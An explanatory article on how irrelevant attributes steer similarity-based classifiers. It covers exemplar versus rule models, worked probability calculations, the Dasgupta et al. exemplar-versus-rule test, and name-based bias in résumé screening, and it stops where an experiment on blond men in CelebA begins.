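# Distractor features and algorithmic bias: how irrelevant attributes steer similarity-based classifiers

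## Classifying by similarity, and what makes an attribute a distractor

A similarity-based classifier is a program that labels a new case by comparing it with cases whose labels are known. Every attribute in the comparison counts towards the result, even if it has nothing to do with the label, so an irrelevant detail can change the label a case gets. Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists have studied how people classify things by similarity. Several common machine learning methods also classify by similarity, and some now help to screen job applicants.

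A computer can sort CVs by measuring how similar the text of each one is to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan tested this method in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), using 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put a name at the top of each CV and changed nothing else. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White American. The first name came from a list of names typical of Black men, Black women, White men or White women. For each job description they kept the 10% of CVs most similar to it, and the first name affected which CVs were selected. The group that benefits varies between systems. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a 2026 test of thirteen language models, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured male candidates, and most of the others favoured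 female ones.

### The basic terms

A classifier takes a description of a case and returns a label, such as "suitable" or "unsuitable". An attribute is any property that can differ between cases, such as years of experience, a first name, or the length of the document. A ranking becomes a classifier when someone sets a cutoff and interviews only the people above it.

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, separate two roles an attribute can play. The discriminant is the attribute that determines the label. A distractor does not determine the label but may co-occur with it in the training data, the labelled cases from which the classifier learns. For an accounting job, the discriminant is the applicant's skill at accounting (in practice a bundle of attributes), and the applicant's first name is a distractor.

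When a distractor and a label are correlated in the training data but not in general, the correlation is spurious. The California Civil Rights Department (2024) gives the example of a hiring tool that rejects women because it mimics the existing features of a male-dominated workforce. Being male does correlate with being an employee in that company's records, but the correlation is spurious because it gives no reason to expect that the next male applicant will do the job better.

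Whether sex is a distractor depends on what the label is supposed to record. If managers used to turn women away, sex helped determine who was labeled "hired", and a classifier that reproduces the pattern has learned that label correctly. Sex is a distractor only for a different label, "able to do the job", which the company's records may not contain.

### How similarity produces a label

Suppose there are two labels, written as +1 and −1, and a store of examples x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …. A similarity function k(x, xᵢ) gives a high number when the new case x resembles the stored example xᵢ and a low one when it does not. The score of the new case is the sum, over all the examples, of label times similarity:

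score(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ · k(x, xᵢ)

A positive score gives the label +1 and a negative score the label −1. Each stored example pulls the new case towards its own label, and the pull is stronger the closer the resemblance. The main kinds of similarity-based classifier differ in what they store and in how they measure resemblance:

- Nearest neighbours: only the few closest examples count, each with one vote.
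- Kernel methods: similarity falls off smoothly with distance, and training usually gives each example its own weight in the sum.
- Prototypes: one average example stands for each label, and the new case takes the label of the nearer average.
- Cosine comparison of embeddings: a model turns each text or image into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar items lie close together, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their closeness.
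- Examples placed in a prompt: a user writes a few labelled cases into the text that a language model receives, and the model labels a further case.

Wilson and Caliskan's screening procedure compares the embedding of each résumé with that of the job description, using cosine similarity. The job description stands in for a stored example of a suitable candidate, and the closest tenth of résumés are labeled as selected.

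It is unclear whether a model that learns from examples in its prompt classifies by similarity. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the model as applying the pattern in the examples to the new query without changing its parameters, but this does not guarantee that it works by adding up resemblances. We also cannot infer how it works from its behavior after finetuning on the same material. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that the two ways of learning have different inductive biases, which are the tendencies that determine how a learner treats cases its training data leave open.

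### Similarity and rules

Rule-based generalization is the alternative to classifying by overall resemblance. It labels new cases by the fewest attributes that explain the training labels and ignores the rest. For example, the rule "applicants with an accounting qualification are suitable" gives the same answer regardless of the applicant's name.

In 1963 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jih-Jie Chang studied how people learn to sort objects into categories. If people sorted only by resemblance, their errors should be predictable from how easily they confuse the objects with one another. The predictions were fairly accurate for objects whose attributes people perceive as a single whole. They had failed two years earlier, when Shepard and other colleagues used objects whose attributes people can easily perceive separately. Participants in that earlier study seemed to attend to the attributes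 that mattered for the category and neglect the others.

Robert Nosofsky built that selective attention into a theory of resemblance in 1986. According to his model, which *The generalized context model* (2012) sets out, people store individual examples, or exemplars, in memory and classify a new object by its similarity to them. The probability of a label is the share of the total similarity that comes from examples with that label. In a common version the similarity between a new object x and a stored one xᵢ is

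k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−Σⱼ αⱼ |xⱼ − xᵢⱼ|)

where j runs over the attributes and αⱼ is the attention that attribute j receives. Setting α to zero for an attribute removes it from the comparison altogether. A learner that keeps every example in memory but gives weight to one attribute only will therefore behave exactly as if it followed a rule. Nosofsky and Johansen used this flexibility to argue that many findings which other psychologists had put down to rules fit a single system based on exemplars.

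The psychologist Emmanuel Pothos argued in 2005 that rules and similarity are the ends of a continuum. On his view, a judgement based on one or a few of an object's properties is a rule, and one based on most of them is overall similarity. Bailey (2005), in *Rules work on one representation; similarity compares two representations*, replied that the processes differ in kind. On Bailey's account, a rule applies abstract knowledge to the object itself, whereas similarity is a relation between the object and a second representation of the same type. The dispute matters less for the study of distractors than it may seem, because a job applicant's name can change a hiring program's result, and so harm the applicant, whether or not the program stores old CVs. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore adopt the continuum and place a learner on it according to its behaviour.

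Neither pure rules nor pure similarity is best for every task. A rule that holds for most cases will misclassify rare exceptions, which comparing them with a few stored exceptions might have prevented. Classifying by similarity fails when the training data lack some combination of attributes and the right answer for that combination depends on one attribute alone.

Classifying by similarity and classifying by rule usually give the same answer. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model had to make a noun from the invented adjective "friquish". The model produced "friquishness", which the review attributes to the resemblance between "friquish" and known words such as "selfish". But a rule that adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness" gives the same noun, so this example doesn't show which strategy the model used.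 A useful test needs training data for which the two strategies give different answers.

### Four combinations and three training sets

Dasgupta and colleagues construct such data from objects with two attributes, each with two values. Colour is the discriminant. Green objects are called "daxes" and purple ones "feps", names with no prior meaning to a person or a machine. Shape, either diamond or circle, is the distractor. Of the four combinations, the experimenters always hold back the green circle for the test and vary the mixture of the other three.

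| Object | True label | Cue conflict | Zero shot | Partial exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green diamond | dax | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Purple circle | fep | 50% | none | 25% |
| Purple diamond | fep | none | 50% | 25% |
| Green circle | dax | test only | test only | test only |

In cue conflict, all daxes are green diamonds and all feps are purple circles, so colour and shape predict the label equally well. Similarity does not determine the label of a green circle, which shares its colour with the daxes and its shape with the feps. How a learner labels it depends on which attribute the learner picks up more readily, a tendency that Dasgupta and colleagues call feature-level bias. People tend to name objects by shape, so they would probably call the green circle a "fep".

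Zero-shot training contains no circles. A learner that follows a rule has only colour to go by, so it labels the green circle "dax". A learner that relies on similarity gives the same answer, because the green circle shares its colour with the green diamond and nothing with the purple diamond. A correct answer shows that the learner has picked up the discriminant and can apply it to an unfamiliar shape.

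Partial exposure adds purple circles to the zero-shot mixture. Both shapes now occur among the feps, so shape cannot be what makes something a fep. Colour alone still explains every label, so a rule-based learner calls the green circle a "dax", as people typically do. A learner that counts shared attributes is now more inclined to answer "fep", because the purple circle has the same shape as the test object. The purple diamond lets a rule-based learner rule out shape, but it shares no attributes with the green circle, so it does not offset the purple circle's effect on the similarity count. With one stored copy of each object, "dax" and "fep" tie.

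The proportions in the table weaken the tie somewhat, because green diamonds outnumber purple circles two to one. If both attributes have equal weight, a plain sum of similarities still favours "dax", but by half the margin it has after zero-shot training. If shape has enough extra weight, the sum favours "fep" instead.

The added circles are correctly labeled, and the earlier rule still fits all of them. But they introduce a spurious correlation of 0.58 between shape and label, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. In cue conflict, the correlation is 1. Dasgupta and colleagues calculate an exemplar-versus-rule (EvR) score by subtracting accuracy after partial exposure from accuracy after zero-shot training. A score near zero indicates that a classifier uses a rule, and a higher score indicates that it uses similarity. The standard neural networks they tested scored as similarity-based.

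### Distractors, proxies and protected attributes

Unlike errors in the shape-and-colour experiment, errors in decisions about people can cause harm. Discussing these decisions requires two more terms, which overlap with "distractor" but don't mean the same thing. A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. For American hiring, Wilson and Caliskan list race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 and over), disability and genetic information. States can protect more characteristics. The California Civil Rights Council's *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) also lists marital status and military or veteran status.

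A proxy is an attribute that carries information about a protected one. California's rules on automated hiring decisions have applied since October 1, 2025 (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025, *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*). They define a proxy as a "characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act" (DCI Consulting, 2026). The definition does not mention the job, so an attribute's link to a protected characteristic determines whether it is a proxy, while its link to the label determines whether it is a distractor.

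Many distractors have nothing to do with legally protected attributes. In an experiment on film reviews, Dasgupta and colleagues used the word "film" as the distractor because it occurs in about half of the reviews and no more often in favourable ones than in unfavourable ones. A program that treats "film" as a sign of a bad review makes mistakes, but these mistakes don't discriminate against a protected group.

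Whether an attribute is a distractor depends on the label being predicted. The same researchers also used photographs of celebrities, with the protected attribute "male" as a distractor in some runs and the label in others. It was the distractor when the task was to tell whether a person's mouth was open. When "male" was the label, the open mouth was the distractor.

The first name on a CV is usually both a distractor and a proxy, since it has no bearing on the work but correlates with sex and race. Its effect does not always depend on those correlations, however. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs that carried a name with the same CVs without one. One model, Gemini-fast, gave an underqualified applicant a lower score when a name was present, whether the name was male or female, and whether it was Black, Hispanic or White. Since the penalty fell on every group, the presence of a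 name was itself a distractor. Comparing only the groups with each other would have missed the penalty wherever it was equal. Differences between groups can matter legally. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) states that an automated system may violate state law if it harms applicants on the basis of protected characteristics.

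The hardest attributes to deal with are proxies that are not distractors. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, mention a recruiting tool at Amazon that discriminated against graduates of all-women's colleges. A degree from such a college strongly indicates the applicant's sex, but it is also part of their education, which an employer has good reason to consider. Wilson and Caliskan point out that signals of identity are often inseparable from achievements directly relevant to the hiring decision.

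## How an irrelevant attribute changes a similarity score

In Nosofsky's generalized context model, each mismatch between a new object and a stored one reduces their similarity by a fixed proportion, so we can calculate how much a distractor affects the label of a new case. Psychologists still use the model. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, published in January 2026, presents the model's equations alongside those of a prototype model.

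### Each mismatch multiplies the similarity

In this model, the similarity between two objects falls exponentially with the sum of their differences on each attribute, with each difference multiplied by the attention αⱼ that the attribute receives. For an attribute with two values, the difference is 0 if the objects match and 1 if they do not. In *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task*, αⱼ is the product of a sensitivity c, which determines how fast similarity falls with distance, and a weight wⱼ. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so a learner that attends more to shape has less attention left for colour.

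The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each mismatched attribute multiplies the similarity by its own factor. This factor is a for a mismatch in colour, the discriminant, and b for a mismatch in shape, the distractor. Both lie between 0 and 1. A smaller factor means that the attribute gets more attention, and a factor of 1 means that it gets none.

The similarity of the test object, the green circle, to each stored object is:

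- Green diamond (dax): b, because only the shape differs.
- Purple circle (fep): a, because only the colour differs.
- Purple diamond (fep): ab, because both differ.

### The three training sets worked by hand

The probability that the learner correctly answers "dax" is the daxes' share of the total similarity. Each kind of object counts in proportion to how common it is in the training set. Half of the objects in every training set are daxes.

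After zero-shot training, the store is half green diamonds and half purple diamonds:

P(dax) = 0.5b / (0.5b + 0.5ab) = 1/(1 + a)

Every stored object is a diamond, so the green circle's unfamiliar shape lowers its similarity to all of them by the same factor, b. This factor cancels, so the shape favours neither label.

In cue conflict, the feps are all purple circles:

P(dax) = 0.5b / (0.5b + 0.5a) = b/(a + b)

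In partial exposure, half of the feps are purple circles and half are purple diamonds:

P(dax) = 0.5b / (0.5b + 0.25a + 0.25ab) = 0.5b / (0.5b + 0.25a(1 + b))

The results for three values of b, with a fixed at 0.5, are:

| Training set | Equal attention (b = 0.5) | More attention to shape (b = 0.2) | Shape ignored (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero shot | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cue conflict | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
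| Partial exposure | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

If a learner pays equal attention to colour and shape, adding purple circles to the training set lowers the probability of the right answer, "dax", from 0.67 to 0.57, though it is still the more likely answer. With b at 0.2, the probability falls to 0.40 and the learner favours the wrong label. If the learner ignores shape, adding purple circles doesn't change the probability of the right answer.

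Dasgupta and colleagues say that a learner that relies on exemplars has no preference between the two labels after partial exposure. This is true if similarity is the number of shared attributes and the training set contains each object once. But their training sets contain as many daxes as feps, and for those sets Nosofsky's model gives a probability of 0.57 rather than 0.5.

The balance between the labels has its own effect. A store with one green diamond, one purple circle and one purple diamond holds twice as many feps as daxes. With equal attention to both attributes, the probability of "dax" is 0.40. Doubling the number of feps also lowers the zero-shot probability, from 0.67 to 0.50, although shape has no influence there. When a classifier mislabels an unfamiliar combination, it is therefore worth checking whether one label is more common in the training data.

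### When the answer reverses

After partial exposure, the learner favours "fep" if 0.25a(1 + b) is greater than 0.5b. Rearranging gives the condition

b < a/(2 − a)

When a is 0.5, the answer reverses once b falls below one third. The threshold for b is always smaller than a, so the distractor must get more attention than the discriminant to reverse the answer. At a = 0.5, it needs about 1.6 times as much. Classifying by similarity is enough to weaken the right answer here, but only a heavily weighted distractor overturns it. The claim that irrelevant details easily steer similarity-based classifiers is therefore too strong without evidence about the weights.

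The condition also depends on how often the distractor occurs with the wrong label. Dasgupta and colleagues write π₀ for the proportion of feps that are circles. If no daxes are circles, the answer reverses when

b < aπ₀ / (1 − a(1 − π₀))

With a still at 0.5, "fep" is the likelier answer only if b is below 0.09 when one fep in ten is a circle, or below 0.5 when all feps are circles. Adding green circles to the daxes in the training set makes "dax" more likely. In the example where b is 0.2 and half of the feps are circles, "dax" becomes the likelier answer again once more than one dax in eight is a green circle.

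The prototype model, which stores averages instead of individual examples, is somewhat harder to mislead. In partial exposure, the average fep is purple and halfway between a diamond and a circle. The green circle's similarity to that average is a√b, so the answer reverses only when b is below a², which means the distractor gets more than twice as much attention as the discriminant.

Several weak distractors can together reverse an answer that none of them could reverse alone. Suppose five irrelevant attributes always vary together, and a mismatch on any one of them multiplies similarity by 0.8. Each gets about a third of the attention that colour gets at a = 0.5. A mismatch on all five multiplies similarity by 0.8⁵, or 0.328, which is just low enough to reverse the answer. A CV can contain such a cluster, since a first name may go together with pronouns, sports and membership of certain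 clubs.

The effect of a weakened answer depends on how the score is used. Nosofsky's model produces probabilities because people do not always give the same answer to the same object. A computer program usually picks whichever label has the larger total, so a fall from 0.67 to 0.57 does not change the label, and an accuracy test would not detect the distractor. But if an employer interviews only applicants who score above 0.6, an applicant whose score falls from 0.67 to 0.57 will not be interviewed.

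### Many irrelevant attributes

Attributes with no link to the label, even in the training data, add random differences to every comparison. These favour neither answer, but they can hide the difference that matters.

Suppose one yes-or-no attribute determines the label and the others are as random as coin tosses. A classifier compares a new case with two stored examples, one with the right label and one with the wrong label. The closer example is the one that matches the new case on more attributes, and a coin toss settles ties. With one irrelevant attribute, the example with the right label is closer 88% of the time. That falls to 67% with 10 irrelevant attributes and 56% with 100. The relevant attribute still adds one mismatch to the example with the wrong label, but with 100 irrelevant attributes, the two examples' chance mismatches typically differ by several.

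A larger set of stored cases helps because it is more likely to contain a close match. In *Average-Case Analysis of a Nearest Neighbor Algorithm*, Langley and Iba (1993) calculated the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour method from the number of training cases and the numbers of relevant and irrelevant attributes. They assumed that a case belongs to the category only if it has all of several required attributes, that the data contain no errors, and that every combination of attributes is equally common. Their calculation combines the probability that a test case lies at a given distance from the category's prototype with the probability that the nearest stored case lies at a given distance from the test case. They then checked the predicted learning curves against experiments on artificial data.

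Langley and Sage (1994), in *Pruning Irrelevant Features from Oblivious Decision Trees*, measured how many training examples different methods needed to reach 95% accuracy. For nearest neighbours, the number grew exponentially with the number of irrelevant attributes, whichever concept was being learned. One reason is that each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of possible cases, so the number of stored examples must also double to cover them equally well.

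The harm was less obvious on real data. Langley and Sage also tried six existing datasets, and on four of them, including voting records and breast cancer cases, nearest neighbours learned as fast as methods that discard attributes. Langley and Sage suspected that the extra attributes in those four did little harm because they were redundant, meaning that they repeated useful information. Nearest neighbours did worst on chess endgames and on a task about the meanings of words.

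Continuous attributes cause a similar difficulty. According to *On the Finite Sample Performance of the Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (1993), if the data are smooth enough, the gap between the nearest neighbor classifier's error and the error it would have with unlimited data shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/d), where m is the number of examples and d is the number of attributes, relevant or not. At that rate, halving the gap takes twice as many examples with 2 attributes and about 1,000 times as many with 20.

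### Learners that treat every direction alike

The problem extends beyond methods that store examples. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved a limit for rotationally invariant learners, which are a broad class. Each case can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per attribute. Rotating the space mixes the attributes, so a new axis might stand for 0.8 times years of experience plus 0.6 times document length. A learner is rotationally invariant if its predictions stay the same whenever the training cases and the new case are rotated together.

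Rotation preserves straight-line distances and angles, so nearest neighbours with ordinary distance and comparison by cosine similarity are both rotationally invariant. Ng also lists as invariant support vector machines with most kernels, and multilayer neural networks whose starting weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction. These learners do not treat the original axes as special. A label that depends on years of experience alone is therefore no easier for them to learn than one that depends on an arbitrary mixture of all the attributes.

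Ng proved that for any rotationally invariant learner, there is a problem where the label depends only on whether one attribute exceeds a threshold, yet the learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to the total number of attributes. This is a worst-case result, so the same learner could still do well on other data.

Some learners avoid the limit. Logistic regression multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability. Programmers often add a penalty for large weights, called regularization, to prevent the weights from fitting accidents of the training data. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values. If one attribute has a weight of 1, either penalty is 1. Splitting that weight equally between two attributes leaves the L1 penalty at 1 but reduces the L2 penalty to 0.5,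 so L2 favors spreading weight over many attributes. L1 does not, and in practice it sets many weights to exactly zero.

Logistic regression is rotationally invariant with the L2 penalty but not with the L1 penalty. Ng showed that the number of examples the L1 version needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant attributes. Going from a thousand attributes to a million doubles the logarithm, whereas a requirement proportional to the number of attributes would rise a thousandfold. In Ng's experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant attribute, the L1 version's error stayed low as the number of attributes rose towards 1,000, while the L2 version's error quickly approached 50%, which is no better than guessing.

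When labels are partly random, rotationally invariant learners remain at a disadvantage even with more examples than attributes. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) showed this for predicting a number from noisy data. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended the result to yes-or-no labels in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*. They assumed that the attributes are independent and that a few of them, s out of d, determine the probability of each label. With m examples, the avoidable part of a rotationally invariant learner's loss is at least on the order of (d − 1)/m, while a simple alternative achieves s·log(d)/m. For 1,000 attributes, one of them relevant, and 10,000 examples, these are about 0.1 and 0.0007, ignoring constants.

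The alternative is standard gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error, except that each weight is the product of two numbers, u and v. Gradient descent changes u in proportion to v and v in proportion to u, so once a weight begins to grow, it grows faster than the others. Ghosh and colleagues also showed that the disadvantage of rotational invariance disappears if the learner receives the exact probability of each label instead of a yes or no. Records of past decisions usually contain only yes-or-no labels.

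### Learning how much each attribute counts

The classical remedy is to learn the attention weights from the training data, so that irrelevant attributes get little or no weight. Langley and Sage's program, OBLIVION, either kept an attribute or removed it entirely. It started with every attribute and, at each step, removed the one whose removal left the highest estimated accuracy. It stopped when any further removal would have lowered that estimate. They noted that the result is equivalent to nearest neighbours with some attributes left out of the distance. The number of examples it needed grew only linearly with the number of irrelevant attributes.

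The coloured shapes show when learning the weights works. Under partial exposure, with a at 0.5 and b at 0.2, the learner gave the green circle only a 0.40 chance of being a dax. Moving all the attention from shape to colour, without changing the total, makes a equal to 0.1 and b equal to 1. The probability of the right label is then 0.91 for the green circle and for every training object. The average for the training objects was 0.74 before the change. A program that adjusts its weights to fit the training data better will therefore move attention to colour and label the green circle correctly.

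The outcome is different if a, the attention to colour, is fixed at 0.5 and the program chooses only b. Ignoring shape gives every training object a 0.67 probability of the right label. Setting b to 0.2 raises the average to 0.74, because shape is correlated with the label in the training set. This improves the fit to the training data but lowers the green circle's probability of the right label from 0.67 to 0.40. Something similar could happen when the data record a discriminant poorly, as a CV does with skill at accounting.

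Newer systems can learn to discount irrelevant attributes before they see a particular dataset. TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, is trained once on many artificial tables. It then labels the unlabelled rows of a new table, using the labelled rows as examples. *TabPFN* (2022) found that adding uninformative attributes made the first version less accurate, and suggested including more such attributes in the artificial tables. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) found the same weakness in standard neural networks and explained it by Ng's result.

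Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, no longer found this weakness in TabPFN. They gave it 1,500 labelled rows with two informative attributes and added random attributes until there were 512 in total. TabPFN remained good at ranking cases of one label above cases of the other throughout. The network also gave the two informative attributes more internal attention than any others.

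No method of learning weights can solve the problem if the distractor and the label always occur together. In cue conflict, any two training objects either match on both colour and shape or differ on both. The probability of the right label for each training object is 1/(1 + ab), so if ab is 0.1, it is 0.91 however the learner divides its attention. But for the green circle, the probability of the right label can range from 0.09 (all attention on shape) to 0.91 (all attention on colour), and more training data of the same kind will not narrow that range.

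Regularization does not help either. Colour and shape carry identical information in cue conflict, so the L2 penalty divides the weight equally between them and the green circle's score is tied. The L1 penalty is the same however the weight is divided. Ng's guarantee for L1 applies to new cases from the same source as the training data, and a source that never produces green circles provides no information about how to label them. The learner's feature-level bias therefore decides the answer.

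Ordinary accuracy tests don't show which attributes a classifier relies on, either. Hu and Ghelichi also added as many as 128 attributes calculated from the two informative ones, and TabPFN performed as well as before. Their test data contained the same relationships as the training data, so the network could have relied on either the original or the calculated attributes and scored equally well.

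## A behavioural test that separates similarity from rules

Ordinary accuracy tests cannot show whether a classifier relies on a distractor, so Dasgupta and colleagues compare how the same learner labels the held-back combination, such as the green circle, after each of the three kinds of training. The test uses only these labels, so it works on any classifier that the tester can retrain, even if nobody understands how it works internally.

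### Two proportions and two scores

In the experiment with coloured shapes, half of the training objects are always daxes, so two proportions describe the whole training set. π₀ is the proportion of feps that are circles, and π₁ is the proportion of daxes that are circles.

| Training set | π₀ | π₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero shot | 0 | 0 |
| Partial exposure | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cue conflict | 1 | 0 |

π₁ is zero in all three because a dax that is a circle would be a green circle. The total number of training objects also stays the same, so neither the amount of data nor the balance between the labels can explain a difference in the results.

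For each training set, the experimenters train the learner many times from different random starting points and average its accuracy, A, on the test combination. They then calculate two scores:

FLB = A(cue conflict) − 0.5

EvR = A(zero shot) − A(partial exposure)

Feature-level bias (FLB) ranges from −0.5 for a learner that always follows the distractor to 0.5 for one that always follows the discriminant. The exemplar-versus-rule score (EvR) cannot exceed 1. A negative EvR is arithmetically possible and would mean the purple circles helped.

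Zero-shot accuracy serves as a baseline. Learners that never pick up the discriminant, or that fail on any unfamiliar shape, do badly after both kinds of training. Taking the difference between the two accuracies keeps this failure from counting as evidence that they rely on similarity. However, a learner that guesses both times gets an EvR of zero, just like a perfect rule-follower. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore discard networks that perform poorly on new cases of the combinations in their training data. Even so, an EvR near zero is weak evidence of rule-following unless zero-shot accuracy is high.

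The EvR score can also miss classification by similarity. If partial exposure weakens the right answer without reversing it, as in Nosofsky's model with equal attention to both attributes, a program that picks the likelier label scores zero. The weakening changes the score only if the test cases vary enough, as photographs and texts usually do, for some to fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

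### Checking the scores on points in a plane

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the test on learners whose behaviour they could predict. The cases were points in a plane. The main text gives 300 points for each label, but a table in the appendix gives a training set of 75. Horizontal position was the discriminant and vertical position was the distractor. Each combination of the two formed a round cluster with a standard deviation of 1, centred 3 units from zero along both axes. The two directions are interchangeable, so no learner had a feature-level bias and accuracy after cue conflict was at chance.

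Logistic regression on the two positions can only divide the plane with a straight line, and its EvR was zero. Adding a third attribute, the product of the two positions, let the model treat a combination differently from the sum of its parts, and its EvR became clearly positive. An L2 penalty reduced the EvR, and an L1 penalty returned it to zero.

A simplified calculation shows why the L1 and L2 penalties favour different solutions. Green and circle are coded as +1, and purple and diamond as −1. After partial exposure, a weight of 1 on colour alone gives the correct scores of +1 for the green diamond and −1 for both purple objects. A mixture gives the same three scores with weights of 2/3 on colour, −1/3 on shape and −1/3 on their product, plus a constant of −1/3, which is usually not penalised. Colour alone has a penalty of 1 under both L1 and L2, while the mixture has a penalty of 4/3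 under L1 and 2/3 under L2, so L1 selects the colour rule and L2 selects the mixture. The green circle scores +1 under the rule but −1/3, or "fep", under the mixture.

Gaussian processes, which are kernel methods that predict a new point's value from the labels of nearby points, represented the other extreme. Dasgupta and colleagues used a version in which the similarity of two points at distance r is exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where the lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls. These models had high EvR scores, which rose as the lengthscale got shorter.

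This effect also has a simple explanation. Put one example at the centre of each training cluster, label it +1 or −1, and let s be the similarity between neighbouring centres, which are 6 units apart. The predicted value for the green circle is s after zero-shot training and s² after partial exposure. Both are positive, so both favour the right label, but s² is smaller and shrinks faster as the lengthscale falls:

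| Lengthscale | After zero shot | After partial exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 5.2 (fitted to the data) | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

A value near zero leaves little room for the scatter of real points, so errors become common.

Small neural networks fell between logistic regression and the Gaussian processes. EvR rose when a network was widened from 2 hidden units to 16, but was no higher in a network with four layers of four units. The experimenters concluded that a network must be flexible enough to draw a complicated boundary before it can behave like an exemplar model, but that flexibility alone does not determine how closely it resembles one.

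### Equal correlation, different behaviour

Partial exposure introduces a spurious correlation between shape and label, so EvR might simply measure how sensitive a learner is to correlations. For a training set with equally many daxes and feps, the size of the correlation is

ρ = (π₀ − π₁) / (2√(β(1 − β)))

where β = (π₀ + π₁)/2 is the share of circles in the whole set. For partial exposure β is 0.25, which gives 0.5/(2 × 0.433), or 0.58. After zero-shot training the formula gives no value, because an attribute that never varies cannot correlate with anything.

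Different mixtures can have the same correlation. Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks on several that share the value 0.58:

| π₀ | π₁ | Green circles in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (partial exposure) | 0 | none |
| 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| 0.66 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 0.825 | 0.25 | 12.5% |

On the points in a plane, accuracy on the test combination was much higher with the alternative mixtures tested than with partial exposure, and closer to its zero-shot level. The correlation alone therefore cannot predict the behaviour. Under Nosofsky's model, one reason is that a stored green circle matches the test object completely, so it counts for more than any other example, especially for a learner whose similarity falls steeply with each mismatch. If a mismatch on either attribute multiplies similarity by 0.1, the probability of "dax" is 0.65 after partial exposure and 0.79 with the last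 mixture in the table.

Dasgupta and colleagues infer that EvR measures something distinct from sensitivity to spurious correlation, but their control supports a weaker conclusion. If π₁ is zero, ρ equals √(π₀/(2 − π₀)), so each correlation corresponds to exactly one mixture. Changing the mixture while keeping ρ at 0.58 therefore requires adding green circles to the training set, and then the test combination is no longer new. The improvement may come largely from those examples. The control does establish that anyone who describes a training set should count the combinations in it instead of reporting one correlation.

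Reducing the share of circles among the feps from 50% to 32% lowers the correlation from 0.58 to 0.44, and so does turning 10% of the daxes into circles. These two repairs to the dataset had different effects on the points in a plane, but the researchers found no clear difference between them on photographs.

### The word "film"

The next test used film reviews from the Internet Movie Database. The label was whether a review was favourable, and the distractor was the word "film". Dasgupta and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and had 20 hidden units each. They kept only the networks that reached 80% accuracy on new reviews of the kinds in their training data.

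Average accuracy on the missing combination was 84% after zero-shot training, 30.1% after partial exposure and 19.7% after cue conflict. For example, the missing combination might be favourable reviews that contain "film". A network whose training reviews never contained the word classified most of these reviews correctly. Once half of the unfavourable training reviews contained it, the network misclassified most of the favourable "film" reviews, even though they still had the wording that had let it succeed before.

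The EvR of 0.54 does not come from similarity alone. The FLB is −0.3, so the network picked up "film" much more readily than the tone of a review, because spotting one word is easier than judging a whole text. In Nosofsky's model, a distractor reverses the answer after partial exposure only if it gets more attention than the discriminant. Accuracy was 30.1%, so most answers did reverse. The network did learn something about tone, since it was more accurate after partial exposure than after cue conflict. To separate the two biases, the experimenters needed pairs of attributes that are about equally easy to learn.

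### Faces

CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, provides such pairs because each picture carries labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes. Dasgupta and colleagues chose six pairs:

| Question the network had to answer | Distractors, one per pair |
|---|---|
| Is the person male? | an open mouth; blond hair; arched eyebrows; high cheekbones |
| Is the person's mouth open? | being male |
| Is the person wearing lipstick? | an open mouth |

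They trained residual networks, a standard design for recognising images, in 18 sizes, combining three depths (10, 18 and 34 layers) with six widths. They trained each size 30 times and discarded any network that was less than 75% accurate on new photographs from the categories in its training data.

Feature-level bias varied widely between pairs. The networks learned "male" more easily than "high cheekbones", while lipstick and an open mouth were about equally easy. In all six pairs, accuracy after partial exposure was either lower than after zero-shot training or not significantly better. EvR varied roughly linearly with feature-level bias when both were plotted on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. EvR was still positive where this line reached zero feature-level bias, which is the study's best evidence that the loss of accuracy has a second cause besides an easily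 learned distractor.

When the experimenters replaced partial exposure with the equal-correlation mixture, which contains 12.5% of the test combination, the line passed through zero. Network size did not affect either score. By contrast, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that deeper networks tend to rely more on shortcuts, meaning distractors that correlate with the label in training.

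### Better results after discarding a combination

Blond men are rare in CelebA. Dasgupta and colleagues left them out of training and then tested networks on them, using the smallest network, with and without one of the neighbouring groups:

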